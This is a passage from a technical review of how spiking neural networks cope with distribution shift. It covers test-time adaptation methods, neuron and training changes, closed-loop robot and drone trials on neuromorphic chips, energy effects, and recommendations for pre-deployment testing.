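The mean and variance are less reliable when they are computed from a single image. In a layer with 8 × 8 positions, a batch of 64 images gives 4,096 values per channel. One image gives only 64, which depend heavily on what the image shows. Zhao and colleagues tested single-image adaptation on one network, a Wide ResNet. Its average error fell from 32.0 to 20.2 per cent with batches of 64 and to 23.9 per cent with single images. Under low contrast, the error fell from 40.9 to 15.2 per cent with batches and to 26.0 per cent with single images. Under JPEG compression, adapting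 to single images raised the error from 24.7 to 26.8 per cent.

Each test also contained only one corruption and a mixture of all ten classes. Zhao and colleagues did not test situations such as a robot's camera facing the same wall for a minute, when the measured statistics would depend on the wall as well as the light.

Their digit experiment shows that adaptation can increase error even with plenty of images. They trained an SNN on photographs of house numbers and tested it on other sets of digits. Adaptation reduced the error on handwritten MNIST digits from 53.5 to 29.7 per cent. On USPS, which contains digits scanned from post, it raised the error from 26.1 to 29.8 per cent, or about 75 more mistakes in 2,007 images. On MNIST-M, a modified version of MNIST, the error rose from 53.1 to 54.2 per cent.

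On the two sets where adaptation did harm, the error fell during the first batches and then rose again. Zhao and colleagues point to the lower average error across the three sets and see no detrimental effect, but a user with USPS digits would be better off without adaptation. Adaptation may have done harm because the new digits differ in shape as well as in signal strength, so their statistics should not match those of the training data.

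Threshold Modulation adds little to a network's calculated energy use. Under Gaussian noise, a VGG-16 network with Threshold Modulation needs 173.3 microjoules per image, 3 per cent more than the same architecture without normalised potentials. If the thresholds are left fixed, it needs 191.5 microjoules, because the noise triggers more spikes. Adjusting the thresholds reduces the number of additions from 203 million to 182 million, which saves more energy than the extra calculations use. These figures are based on operation counts, not measurements on a chip.

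Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the scale a and shift b to make the predictions more confident. This lowered the ResNet-20's average error only from 25.2 to 24.8 per cent. The adjustment requires backpropagation, and in a test on the VGG-16 it raised the calculated energy about sevenfold.

### Making altered copies agree

Luo and colleagues designed SPACE to adapt an SNN to one input at a time. It changes the network's weights in five steps:

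1. Make 32 altered copies of the input with AugMix.
2. Run the copies through the network and count the spikes at each position in each channel of a late layer.
3. Convert the counts in each channel into positive shares that add up to 1, with a softmax function.
4. Compare the resulting maps for all 496 pairs of copies, and take one gradient step that makes them more similar.
5. Classify the original input with the adjusted network.

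The similarity of two maps is the product of their shares at each position, summed over all positions and averaged over the channels. Suppose a channel has four positions. If both copies produce three spikes at the first position and none elsewhere, their similarity is 0.76. If one copy produces its three spikes at the second position instead, the similarity falls to 0.08. But if both copies produce one spike at every position, the similarity is only 0.25, although the maps are identical. The gradient step therefore also favors concentrating the spikes in a few places, which may account for some of the gain.

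At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, SPACE raised the average accuracy of the VGG9 from 66.6 to 71.0 per cent. MEMO, an older method for conventional networks that makes the predictions for altered copies of an image agree, achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 69.2 per cent. SPACE's gains were smaller on other image tests. For example, accuracy rose from 40.6 to 41.6 per cent on CIFAR-100-C and from 41.9 to 45.1 per cent on the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R.

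SPACE raised the VGG9's accuracy by 11 points under impulse noise and by 9 under fog, but only from 22.5 to 23.9 per cent under low contrast. Silent neurons may explain the small gain under low contrast. The surrogate gradient that Luo and colleagues describe is zero for a neuron below its threshold, so a gradient step cannot directly reactivate a neuron that has stopped firing. Threshold Modulation needs no gradient and can lower the threshold until the neuron fires again.

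Luo and colleagues also tried matching the copies' spikes at every time step instead of their total counts. Accuracy fell slightly, to 66.1 per cent. They suggest that the network adapted too closely to the altered copies. The result is also weak evidence against disrupted spike timing as the main cause of the errors. If timing were the main cause, restoring it might have helped more than restoring the counts. The evidence is weak because with Poisson coding, which this network probably uses, spike times vary randomly even between two presentations of the same image.

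Luo and colleagues also tested SITA, another baseline, which updates batch normalisation statistics from altered copies of one image. It left the VGG9's accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.4 per cent. They argue that changing these statistics hardly alters the spikes of a sparse network. This cannot be true of SNNs in general, because new statistics halved the error of the ResNet-20 that Zhao and colleagues tested. The two experiments differ in batch size, architecture and type of normalisation, any of which could explain the different results.

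On DVS Gesture-C, SPACE raised average accuracy from 59.9 to 65.9 per cent, while MEMO reached 60.2 per cent. The last column gives the share of each corruption's accuracy loss that SPACE recovered.

| Corruption | Before (%) | With SPACE (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractory period | 36.7 | 52.3 | 27% |
| Time jitter | 31.1 | 43.2 | 19% |
| Dropped pixels | 53.0 | 57.2 | 10% |
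| Dropped events | 54.5 | 58.0 | 9% |
| Uniform noise | 91.7 | 92.4 | too little loss to compare |
| Spatial jitter | 92.0 | 92.4 | too little loss to compare |

With the longer refractory period, the adjusted network classified 41 more of the 264 recordings correctly, even though the adjustment did not restore the missing events. At least part of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from how the network handled the sparser data. The remaining loss could come from the missing information or from a limit of the method. Training a network on recordings with the same corruption would help distinguish these two explanations.

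Luo and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.8 and chose the one that performed best, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C also depended on the number of copies. It was 66.6 per cent without adaptation, 54.6 per cent with two copies and 69.8 per cent with eight, and 128 copies were hardly better than 32. With 32 copies, classifying an image took 0.345 seconds on graphics processors, compared with 0.144 seconds without SPACE.

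### Why the two methods cannot be ranked

On CIFAR-10-C, Threshold Modulation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-20 by 21.5 percentage points from 53.3 per cent, and SPACE raised that of a VGG9 by 4.5 points from 66.6 per cent. These gains are not directly comparable, because the ResNet-20 had more accuracy to recover and the networks used different numbers of time steps. Threshold Modulation also used 64 images with the same corruption for each update, while SPACE used a single image.

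The single-image test of Threshold Modulation does not show which method is better, because it used a Wide ResNet with special training. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same network with the same number of images, without choosing the learning rate on the test data.

The methods also suit different devices. Threshold Modulation requires an SNN trained with normalised membrane potentials but does not change its weights. SPACE works on an existing SNN but must run backpropagation for every input. Neither method requires information about what has changed, whereas the parameter conversions for a new sampling rate require the ratio of the step lengths.

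### Finer outputs and smaller weights

Zhang and colleagues use burst neurons to address another possible cause, the coarse output of binary neurons. A burst neuron can fire up to four spikes in a time step. The number of spikes is the amount by which its potential exceeds the threshold, divided by the threshold and rounded to the nearest whole number. An excess of 1.3 times the threshold gives one spike, and 1.6 times gives two.

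Zhang and colleagues combine these neurons with a penalty on the weights during training. A disturbance in one layer reaches the next through the weights, so smaller weights pass on less of it. For a channel that is active on the current image, the penalty is the channel's activity multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. For a silent channel, the penalty discourages weights larger than those of any active channel, because a silent channel with large weights could have a large effect if noise made it fire.

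The next table shows the two changes separately. The burst neuron builds on MPSN, a binary design. Each cell gives clean and corrupted accuracy in per cent, and the ImageNet networks have 18 layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MPSN | 96.2 / 85.2 | 67.9 / 29.1 |
| Burst neurons | 96.2 / 85.4 | 69.9 / 31.3 |
| Burst neurons and weight penalty | 96.3 / 86.0 | 69.9 / 31.6 |
| Conventional | 95.8 / 84.7 | 69.8 / 34.4 |

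On ImageNet-C, burst firing adds 2.2 points of accuracy and the weight penalty another 0.3. Much of this gain reflects better accuracy on clean images. Retention rises from 0.429 to 0.452, compared with 0.493 for the conventional network, so the two changes together close about a third of the gap in retention. Coarse outputs seem to be one cause of the gap, but probably not the only one. The outputs of burst neurons are still fairly coarse, since each neuron can send only 0 to 16 spikes in four time steps. Part of the improvement may also come from starting the burst neurons with trained MPSN weights.

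On CIFAR-10-C, the weight penalty appears to help more than burst firing, but both gains are below one point and come from single training runs. It is also unclear whether the penalty helps because the network is spiking, since Zhang and colleagues did not train their conventional network with a similar penalty.

The extra spikes also use energy. On CIFAR-10, the burst network needs a calculated 1.82 millijoules per image, which reduces the energy saving over the conventional network from twelvefold to about fourfold.

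### A leak that grows with the input

Bai, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks*, changed the leak instead of the output. In their neuron, the fraction α of the potential that remains after each step depends on the recent input D, a trace that rises with each incoming spike and then fades:

- Remaining fraction: α(t) = 1 − g − C·D(t)
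- Potential: V(t) = α(t)·V(t−1) + W·D(t), minus the threshold if the neuron has just fired

Here g is a fixed leak, W is the usual weight, and C is a second learned weight that controls how strongly the input increases the leak. Another function keeps α within a suitable range. With many inputs, each has its own W and C.

If the input stays constant and the neuron doesn't fire, the potential settles at W·D/(g + C·D). With g = 0.1, C = 0.1, W = 0.2 and D = 1, this level is 1, and doubling the input raises it to 1.33. In an ordinary LIF neuron with the same weight and a fixed leak of 0.2, the level doubles from 1 to 2. The gated neuron is therefore less sensitive to an overall change in the input rate.

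Bai and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of random input noise on the membrane potential. With these numbers, the gated neuron's noise has half the standard deviation of the LIF neuron's, but a small lasting change in the input also has half the effect it has in the LIF neuron. The formula therefore does not show that the gated neuron separates signal from noise any better, and only a classification test can do that.

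These tests used TIDIGITS, a set of spoken digits converted into spikes, and SHD. All the networks had one hidden layer and were trained on clean recordings. In testing, either every channel had a 0.6 per cent chance of an extra spike at each time step, or each spike had a 30 per cent chance of being removed. An SHD recording has 700 channels and about 250 steps, so it gains about 1,050 spikes when spikes are added. The table gives the accuracy of recurrent networks, in per cent, on clean recordings, recordings with added spikes and recordings with removed spikes.

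| Network | TIDIGITS | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 97.1 / 23.6 / 86.8 | 78.2 / 27.5 / 52.3 |
| LSTM | 97.9 / 65.1 / 79.3 | 86.9 / 41.6 / 64.6 |
| LIF | 97.8 / 73.2 / 89.6 | 75.8 / 9.2 / 57.4 |
| Adaptive LIF | 97.5 / 84.0 / 86.2 | 82.1 / 46.6 / 63.3 |
| Gated neuron | 99.1 / 94.8 / 96.7 | 87.8 / 79.0 / 61.9 |

These results include conventional networks, which most studies that try to restore accuracy leave out, and they do not show that SNNs are consistently weaker. With added spikes, the LIF network does better than both conventional networks on TIDIGITS but worse than both on SHD.

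The gated neuron has a large advantage when the noise adds spikes. When spikes are missing, it performs best on TIDIGITS but falls behind the LSTM and the adaptive LIF network on SHD. This fits the mechanism, because a leak that grows with activity protects most against too much input.

In a feed-forward network on TIDIGITS with added spikes, removing the input-dependent part of the leak lowered accuracy from 95.3 to 46.8 per cent. Removing only the fixed part lowered it to 86.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the input-dependent part.

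The size of the advantage is less certain. Bai and colleagues trained the gated network three times and used the best run for the noise tests, and they acknowledge that the shared settings may not be ideal for the other models. Their results are also inconsistent in places. For the feed-forward gated network on TIDIGITS with both added and removed spikes, they report 78.1 per cent in the main comparison but 95.4 per cent in the test of the leak's components.

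### Removing unnecessary detail during training

In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) proposed a fix that keeps the ordinary LIF neuron and changes only the training objective. They argue that an SNN's hidden layers retain image details that aren't needed to recognise the class, and that noise can disturb these details. Their method therefore draws the representations of images from the same class together.

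During training, the network describes each image by a bell curve with a mean and a variance in each hidden dimension. It also learns one such curve for each class. The training loss is

L = classification error + β·KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's curve is from the curve of its class. In one dimension, if both curves have the same width, KL is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. With the usual β of 0.4, an image one standard deviation from its class adds 0.2 to the loss, and an image two standard deviations away adds 0.8. The classification error keeps the classes apart. After training, the network no longer needs the class curves.

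The baseline was a spiking VGG-9 with the ordinary training objective. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the new objective raised accuracy from 78.5 to 81.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 50.2 to 51.3 per cent on CIFAR-100. With 30 per cent of pixels replaced by black or white, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

An older information-bottleneck method, which draws all classes towards a single curve, already reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 under the strongest Gaussian noise. Most of that gain therefore comes from discarding detail in general, and the separate class curves add little.

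The new objective may lower clean accuracy by more than it raises noisy accuracy. In another table, Zha and colleagues report that it lowers clean accuracy from 92.9 to 89.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.8 to 64.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the noise tests, in which the same method scored 90.0 per cent with a tenth of the pixels replaced, slightly more than on clean images.

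It is unclear whether the training images also contained noise. If they did, the experiment is closer to the earlier ones on training with noise than to a test of an unfamiliar shift. The robustness tests include no conventional network, so they cannot show whether retaining unnecessary detail is a particular problem for SNNs.

### Training on distorted pictures

AugMix can also distort the training images, so that the network learns to recognise objects despite distortions. Zhao and colleagues used it only for their Wide ResNet. Before any adaptation, that network misclassified 32.0 per cent of CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, while their four other spiking architectures misclassified 46 to 54 per cent.

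The experiments did not include a Wide ResNet trained without AugMix, so the difference could also come from the architecture. On CIFAR-100-C, the Wide ResNet's error was only slightly lower than the ResNet-20's, at 69.5 per cent against 71.7 per cent. Under the brightness corruption, its error was higher, at 54.4 per cent against 43.9 per cent.

Even after the Wide ResNet had been trained on distorted pictures, Threshold Modulation lowered its error to 20.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and 48.7 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. That training had therefore not removed the mismatch between the network's stored statistics and the new data.

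## Closed-loop tests, neuromorphic chips and use at the edge

Nearly all the experiments so far scored separate images or recordings. On a robot, each output of the network moves the camera and so changes the next input. In this closed loop, an error can matter less, because a robot that turns the wrong way can turn back, or more, because a single collision may end the trial. If every decision carried a 1 per cent risk of a collision, a robot would get through 100 decisions without one 37 per cent of the time, and at a 2 per cent risk only 13 per cent of the time. Accuracy on still images is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot will cope with a shift.

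### Object search in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues tested SpikingNav in RoboTHOR, a simulator of indoor scenes. In point navigation, the agent receives the position of its target. In object search, it receives only an object category and has to find an example with its camera. For comparison, they rebuilt an existing conventional agent, which they called ANNNav, with the same data processing, training and evaluation. ANNNav has 14 million parameters and uses 4.21 billion operations per decision, compared with 12.1 million and 0.97 billion for SpikingNav.

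The table gives classification accuracy for the visual encoders and the share of successful trials for the complete agents, all in per cent.

| Test | ANNNav | SpikingNav |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, clean ImageNet | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Encoder, ImageNet-C | 34.4 | 31.3 |
| Point navigation, clean | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Object search, clean | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| Object search, average of seven corruptions | 8.5 | 13.7 |

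The spiking encoder is less robust than the ANN encoder at classification but more robust in object search, where SpikingNav keeps 40 per cent of its clean success rate and ANNNav keeps 27 per cent.

The seven corruptions are low light, motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise, spatter, a cracked lens and a narrower field of view. ANNNav did slightly better only with the narrower field of view. ImageNet-C has no counterpart to the cracked lens or the narrower view, so the different mix of corruptions may explain part of the reversal.

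Under these corruptions, SpikingNav fails in about 86 of 100 searches and ANNNav in about 92, so neither agent would be useful. Even with clean images, both fail in roughly two thirds of searches. In point navigation, both nearly always succeed on clean images, but SpikingNav takes longer routes. It scores 72.9 per cent on a measure that gives less credit for detours, compared with 82.1 per cent for ANNNav. Zhang and colleagues report that SpikingNav did substantially better than ANNNav under several of the corruptions in this task too.

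### Which part of SpikingNav is more robust

To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues replaced ANNNav's vision and policy modules one at a time. The policy module keeps a memory of earlier views and selects the next action.

| Vision | Policy | Clean success (%) | Corrupted success (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conventional | conventional | 31.1 | 8.5 | 0.27 |
| spiking | conventional | 30.7 | 9.6 | 0.31 |
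| conventional | spiking | 31.0 | 10.2 | 0.33 |
| spiking | spiking | 34.1 | 13.7 | 0.40 |

Under corruption, the spiking vision module alone adds 1.1 points and the spiking policy alone adds 1.8. Together they add 5.3 points, well above the sum of 2.9. Less than one point of the 5.3 comes from the full agent's better performance on clean images, and the rest comes from better retention.

These differences are small, and reinforcement learning often gives quite different results from one training run to the next. The paper's table gives one value per agent and no spread across runs, so the large joint effect could reflect either a lucky run of the full agent or a real benefit of combining the modules.

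It is also doubtful whether the spikes themselves make the policy more robust. Both the recurrent connections and the choice of action use the membrane potentials left after the reset, so the spikes trigger resets but carry no signal between neurons. The module is in effect a recurrent network with continuous values and an unusual activation function, which passes on values below the threshold and sets values above it to zero.

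Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to potentials that accumulate evidence over time and reset after a spike. Accumulation averages out disturbances that change from one view to the next, such as speckle noise. But they report especially clear gains under motion blur, defocus blur and a cracked lens. Defocus and cracks affect every view in much the same way. The reset may matter more for these lasting disturbances, because it stops them from pushing a potential ever higher. Their spike-margin condition does little to explain these gains, since it covers only disturbances too small to change any spike.

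Testing a conventional policy with the same leak and connections but an ordinary activation function would show whether the reset makes the difference. Another spiking agent in the comparison, which combines LIF neurons with a conventional type of gated memory, found the object in only 23.4 per cent of clean searches, so spikes alone do not make a good navigator. Model size matters too. A conventional agent with about 40 million parameters, built on the pretrained vision model CLIP, reached 47.0 per cent on clean images. Zhang and colleagues did not test it under corruption, and they note that their results may not extend to larger models.

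### SpikingNav's vision module on a chip

Zhang and colleagues also ran part of SpikingNav on Thruster-V2, a neuromorphic chip whose design is still unpublished. They used one core for the vision module, including the step that combines the image with the target category. The policy did not run on the chip, so the trial did not include navigation.

Each sample took 2.13 billion clock cycles, or 3.4 seconds at the chip's 625 million cycles per second, and used 3.92 joules. A search with 100 decisions would need almost six minutes and 392 joules for vision alone.

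An estimate based on operation counts would have been far lower. At the 4.6 picojoules that Zhao and colleagues use for a multiply-and-add operation, the whole agent's 0.97 billion operations would consume about 4.5 millijoules, nearly 900 times less than the chip consumed running the vision module. Zhang and colleagues say that this first version prioritizes compatibility and programmability over efficiency, and they expect better use of sparse activity to reduce the energy needed. The energy savings calculated for other SNNs still need to be checked against measurements on a chip.

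The chip measurements cover cycles, current and energy but not accuracy, and none of the input was deliberately corrupted. The trial shows that the vision module can run on neuromorphic hardware, but the evidence for its robustness comes entirely from simulation.

### Landing a drone in changed light

In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2024) changed the light while an SNN on a chip was controlling a drone. The drone carried two of Intel's Loihi chips and an event camera pointed at the floor. About 200 times a second, the network of 28,800 neurons estimated how fast the floor moved across each of the image's four corners. A linear controller, trained in simulation, turned these estimates into flight commands.

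The vision network learned from 25 minutes of recordings over a textured floor under constant light. The researchers then tested the drone's landing in four lighting conditions, which they called light, darkish, flickering and darkest. It landed successfully in all but the darkest.

During the landing, the controller's target for vertical speed divided by height is 0.5 per second. At a height of 2 metres the drone should descend at 1 metre per second, and at 0.2 metres it should descend at 0.1 metres per second. If the network's estimate were half the true ratio, the controller would let the drone descend twice as fast as intended. In the darkest setting, the camera produced almost no events, and the estimates were too far from the true speed for a successful landing.

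Flickering light instead made the camera send far more events, most of them unrelated to the drone's motion, but the drone still landed successfully. It probably helped that the network receives at most 90 events from each corner in every 5-millisecond step. On ordinary recordings, this limit also reduced the SNN's average motion error from 0.082 to 0.077 pixels per step.

The trial does not show whether a conventional network would have coped with the dark. On recordings under constant light, a conventional recurrent network had an error of 0.057 pixels, compared with 0.083 for the SNN at the Loihi chip's reduced precision, but the conventional network was not tested in flight. It would probably also fail if the camera produced almost no output. The main results show example landings but no success rate over many flights, so they indicate only roughly where the system stops working.

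In the preprint of the same paper, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) describe the test with a hand-tuned controller instead of the trained one. The landing again failed only in the darkest setting, so the visual estimate is a more likely cause of the failure than the trained controller.

Slow motion is difficult for a similar reason. When the drone hardly moves, the floor produces few events and most events come from noise, so the speed estimates become less reliable. A robot can therefore cause a distribution shift by slowing down, even if the light stays the same.

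### Robots on new routes and in real rooms

*Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (Jiang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) tests two SNNs on a drone that has to fly past obstacles to a target. One runs on an ordinary onboard computer and estimates depth from the camera's events, and a smaller one runs on Loihi and chooses the path. The Loihi device was not compatible with the onboard computer, so they exchanged data by radio through a second computer.

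In simulation, the spiking system and its conventional counterpart each reached the target in 139 of 144 flights. Both did slightly worse at the lowest speed, each succeeding in 45 of 48 flights. The researchers explain that distant objects trigger fewer events when the drone flies slowly, so the system reacts later to obstacles. These equal success rates provide no evidence that spiking makes the problem worse.

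The spiking drone then reached its target in 7 of 10 real flights indoors and 9 of 10 outdoors. Its overall success rate fell from 97 per cent in simulation to 80 per cent in real flights, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Jiang, Zhou and Fang point to the real camera's narrower field of view and to inaccurate depth measurements, which they had used as training targets. They did not fly the conventional version or deliberately vary the light. The drone also used an ordinary camera to work out its position, so even a perfectly robust SNN would not have made the whole system robust in the dark.

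In *A compact neuromorphic system for ultra-energy-efficient, on-device robot localization*, Hines, Milford and Fischer (2024) put a place-recognition network on Speck, the event-driven chip that Du and colleagues used. A six-legged robot walked a route to learn its places, then walked it again. On the second walk, the network's top match was correct 64 per cent of the time indoors and 33 per cent outdoors. A simple method that compares images pixel by pixel scored 36 and 29 per cent.

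Hines and colleagues suspect that turns caused many of the outdoor errors, because a turning camera triggers events across the whole picture and activates neurons for many places at once. On recordings from a car driving an 8-kilometre route, where the camera was steadier, the network's top match was correct 88 per cent of the time. Both the learning and test drives took place at sunset, so the result does not show whether the network would recognise the route in different light. They also did not compare it with a conventional neural network.

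### Why repair is harder on the device

In the laboratory, a researcher can correct for a shift by collecting labelled examples and retraining the network, but a deployed device usually has no labels. A gesture sensor, for example, has no record of which gesture the user meant, so it cannot calculate its own accuracy or train directly on its errors.

The weights on a chip may also be fixed. Some chips can change weights during use, but Zhao and colleagues note that the available learning methods were not designed for adaptation without labels. Simple local rules work poorly on information spread over longer periods. Versions of e-prop, the training rule of Bellec and colleagues, can run on some chips but still need labelled samples or repeated training.

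Batch normalisation causes a further difficulty. Before deployment, engineers usually fold its mean μ, standard deviation σ, learned scale a and learned shift b into the weights to save computation:

- New weight: W′ = a·W/σ
- New bias: b′ = b − a·μ/σ

The output is the same, but μ and σ no longer exist as separate numbers on the chip. If the light changes and σ needs a new value, the device has to rewrite every weight in the channel, which means 576 weights for a 3 × 3 filter over 64 input channels. Threshold Modulation avoids rewriting the weights, but not every chip can calculate the statistics it needs. The Speck chip has no clock to add biases at every step, so Du and colleagues had to train their networks without them.

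Storing weights at low precision can cancel small corrections. The drone's Loihi network stores each weight in steps of 8 between −256 and 248, so a correction smaller than 4 disappears when the chip rounds the weight. SPACE, which adjusts weights by gradient descent, would have to make fairly large changes or keep a more precise copy of the weights elsewhere.

Calculating gradients also takes memory. When Paredes-Vallés and colleagues trained the drone's network, they calculated gradients over five time steps at once. Each of the network's 28,800 neurons has two state variables, so storing them for five steps at 2 bytes each would take 576 kilobytes, while a core on the Speck chip has 64 kilobytes. Gradients take more energy too. When Zhao and colleagues added gradient steps to Threshold Modulation, the calculated energy rose to about seven times its previous level, but accuracy on noisy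 images improved by only 0.4 points.

A device can itself cause a distribution shift. Karilanova and colleagues describe sensors that switch to a lower sampling rate to save power, which makes each time step longer than in training. They also describe networks that run at the sensor on finer data than they were trained on, because the sensors could send only coarse data to the central computer for training.

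The device sets its own sampling rate, so it can apply the parameter conversion that matches each change. But that conversion includes a correction to the first normalisation layer, which may already have been merged into the weights. Engineers could prepare and test a separate set of parameters for each sampling rate in advance, if the chip has enough memory to hold them all.

### Shift also changes energy use and speed

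A standard conventional network performs the same number of operations on every image. In an SNN, the number depends on the spikes, so a shift can change the energy use as well as the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimate the energy per image as follows:

Energy = 4.6 pJ × multiply-and-adds + 0.9 pJ × additions + 3.7 pJ × separate multiplications

pJ stands for picojoules. The multiply-and-adds come from the first layer, which receives pixel values. In later layers, the number of additions is the firing rate times the number of time steps times the number of connections. The separate multiplications come from normalising the potentials.

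The spiking VGG-16 without normalised potentials uses about 168 microjoules, of which 8.5 go to its 1.84 million multiply-and-adds and 159.6 to its 177 million additions. If a shift made the network perform 50 per cent more additions, the total would rise to about 248 microjoules. If low contrast silenced most neurons and removed 80 per cent of the additions, the total would fall to about 40 microjoules. A sudden drop in energy use can therefore be a sign that the network has stopped working.

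The 168 microjoules already apply to images with Gaussian noise. The example shows how strongly energy use depends on spiking, but not how much a typical distribution shift would change it.

In the drone study, faster recordings contain more events. The table shows the measured effect on the SNN on Loihi and on a conventional recurrent network on a Jetson Nano, a small graphics computer. The more precise energy figures for Loihi come from the 2023 preprint.

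| Motion | Events per inference | SNN energy (µJ) | SNN inferences per second | Conventional network energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 28.6 | 7.2 | 1,637 | 27.5 |
| medium | 106.9 | 20.6 | 411 | 27.9 |
| fast | 186.6 | 27.2 | 274 | 27.5 |

The SNN's energy per inference rises almost fourfold from slow to fast motion, while the conventional network's hardly changes. But the SNN still uses about a thousand times less energy, microjoules per inference rather than millijoules. These figures leave out the hardware's idle power, which is about 0.94 watts for the Loihi test board. At 200 inferences a second, going from slow to fast motion would add only about 4 milliwatts to that.

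The loss of speed could be a greater problem. The drone needs 200 inferences a second, or one every 5 milliseconds, and the chip runs 274 a second with fast motion. If the time per inference kept growing as it does between medium and fast motion, about 275 events would take up the full 5 milliseconds, and the limit of 90 events per corner allows up to 360. Strong flicker could then make the controller late even if the network's estimates were still accurate. This is a rough extrapolation, and the benchmark leaves out the time to move data on and off the chip.

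Speck's power use also depends on how many events it receives. It averaged 2.7 milliwatts while Hines and colleagues tested their robot, and less when the robot stood still and the camera sent few events.

Some SNNs also vary the number of time steps they run for each input. Du and colleagues combined their training method with one that stops the network as soon as its confidence is high enough. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 96.6 per cent accuracy with an average of 1.2 time steps. A shift that lowered the network's confidence would make it run for more steps, which would increase energy use and delay.

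### What to test before deployment

A pre-deployment test should run the final network on the actual chip with the actual sensor, because moving a network from software to an event-driven chip can alone reduce its accuracy. If the network controls a robot, its decisions during the test should affect what the camera sees next.

The test conditions should come from the intended place of use, with their strength in physical units. For a drone with an event camera, they could include:

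- light from the brightest to the darkest expected level in lux, with and without flickering lamps
- the slowest and fastest expected motion, and sharp turns
- every sampling rate and camera setting that the device can select
- hot pixels, background noise and missing events at the rates measured on ageing sensors
- likely combinations, such as fast flight in dim light

For each condition, the team should record the success rate, the energy per decision and the longest delay. It should also run the same trials on a conventional network of similar size and precision, trained on data with the same kinds of noise and light. That comparison shows whether the SNN is the better choice for the device, but not whether either network is good enough to release.

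If the device adapts during use, the team should run each trial both with and without adaptation, because adaptation can lower accuracy as well as raise it. The input should arrive in a realistic order, including long periods when the view barely changes and a return to normal light.

Success in a small number of trials is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Ten flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 5 per cent takes 59 such flights. The outdoor result of Jiang, Zhou and Fang, nine successes in ten, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

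Before the trials begin, the team should set a minimum success rate and a maximum delay based on the harm that a failure could cause. A system that misses either limit in any expected condition should not be released, even if it has a good average over all conditions or high retention. SpikingNav retains more of its performance than ANNNav, but it still fails in 86 per cent of corrupted searches, so it is not ready for a home with poor lighting or a robot with a cracked lens.

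The team could instead restrict the device to conditions in which it passed, but only if the device can detect when it has left them. The number of events alone is not a sufficient warning for the drone, because the camera sends few events both in the dark and when the drone hovers almost motionless in good light. A separate light sensor could distinguish the two and keep the drone from flying in the dark. Without such a safeguard, the team should not release any drone that might have to land in light similar to the darkest setting, where the landing failed.
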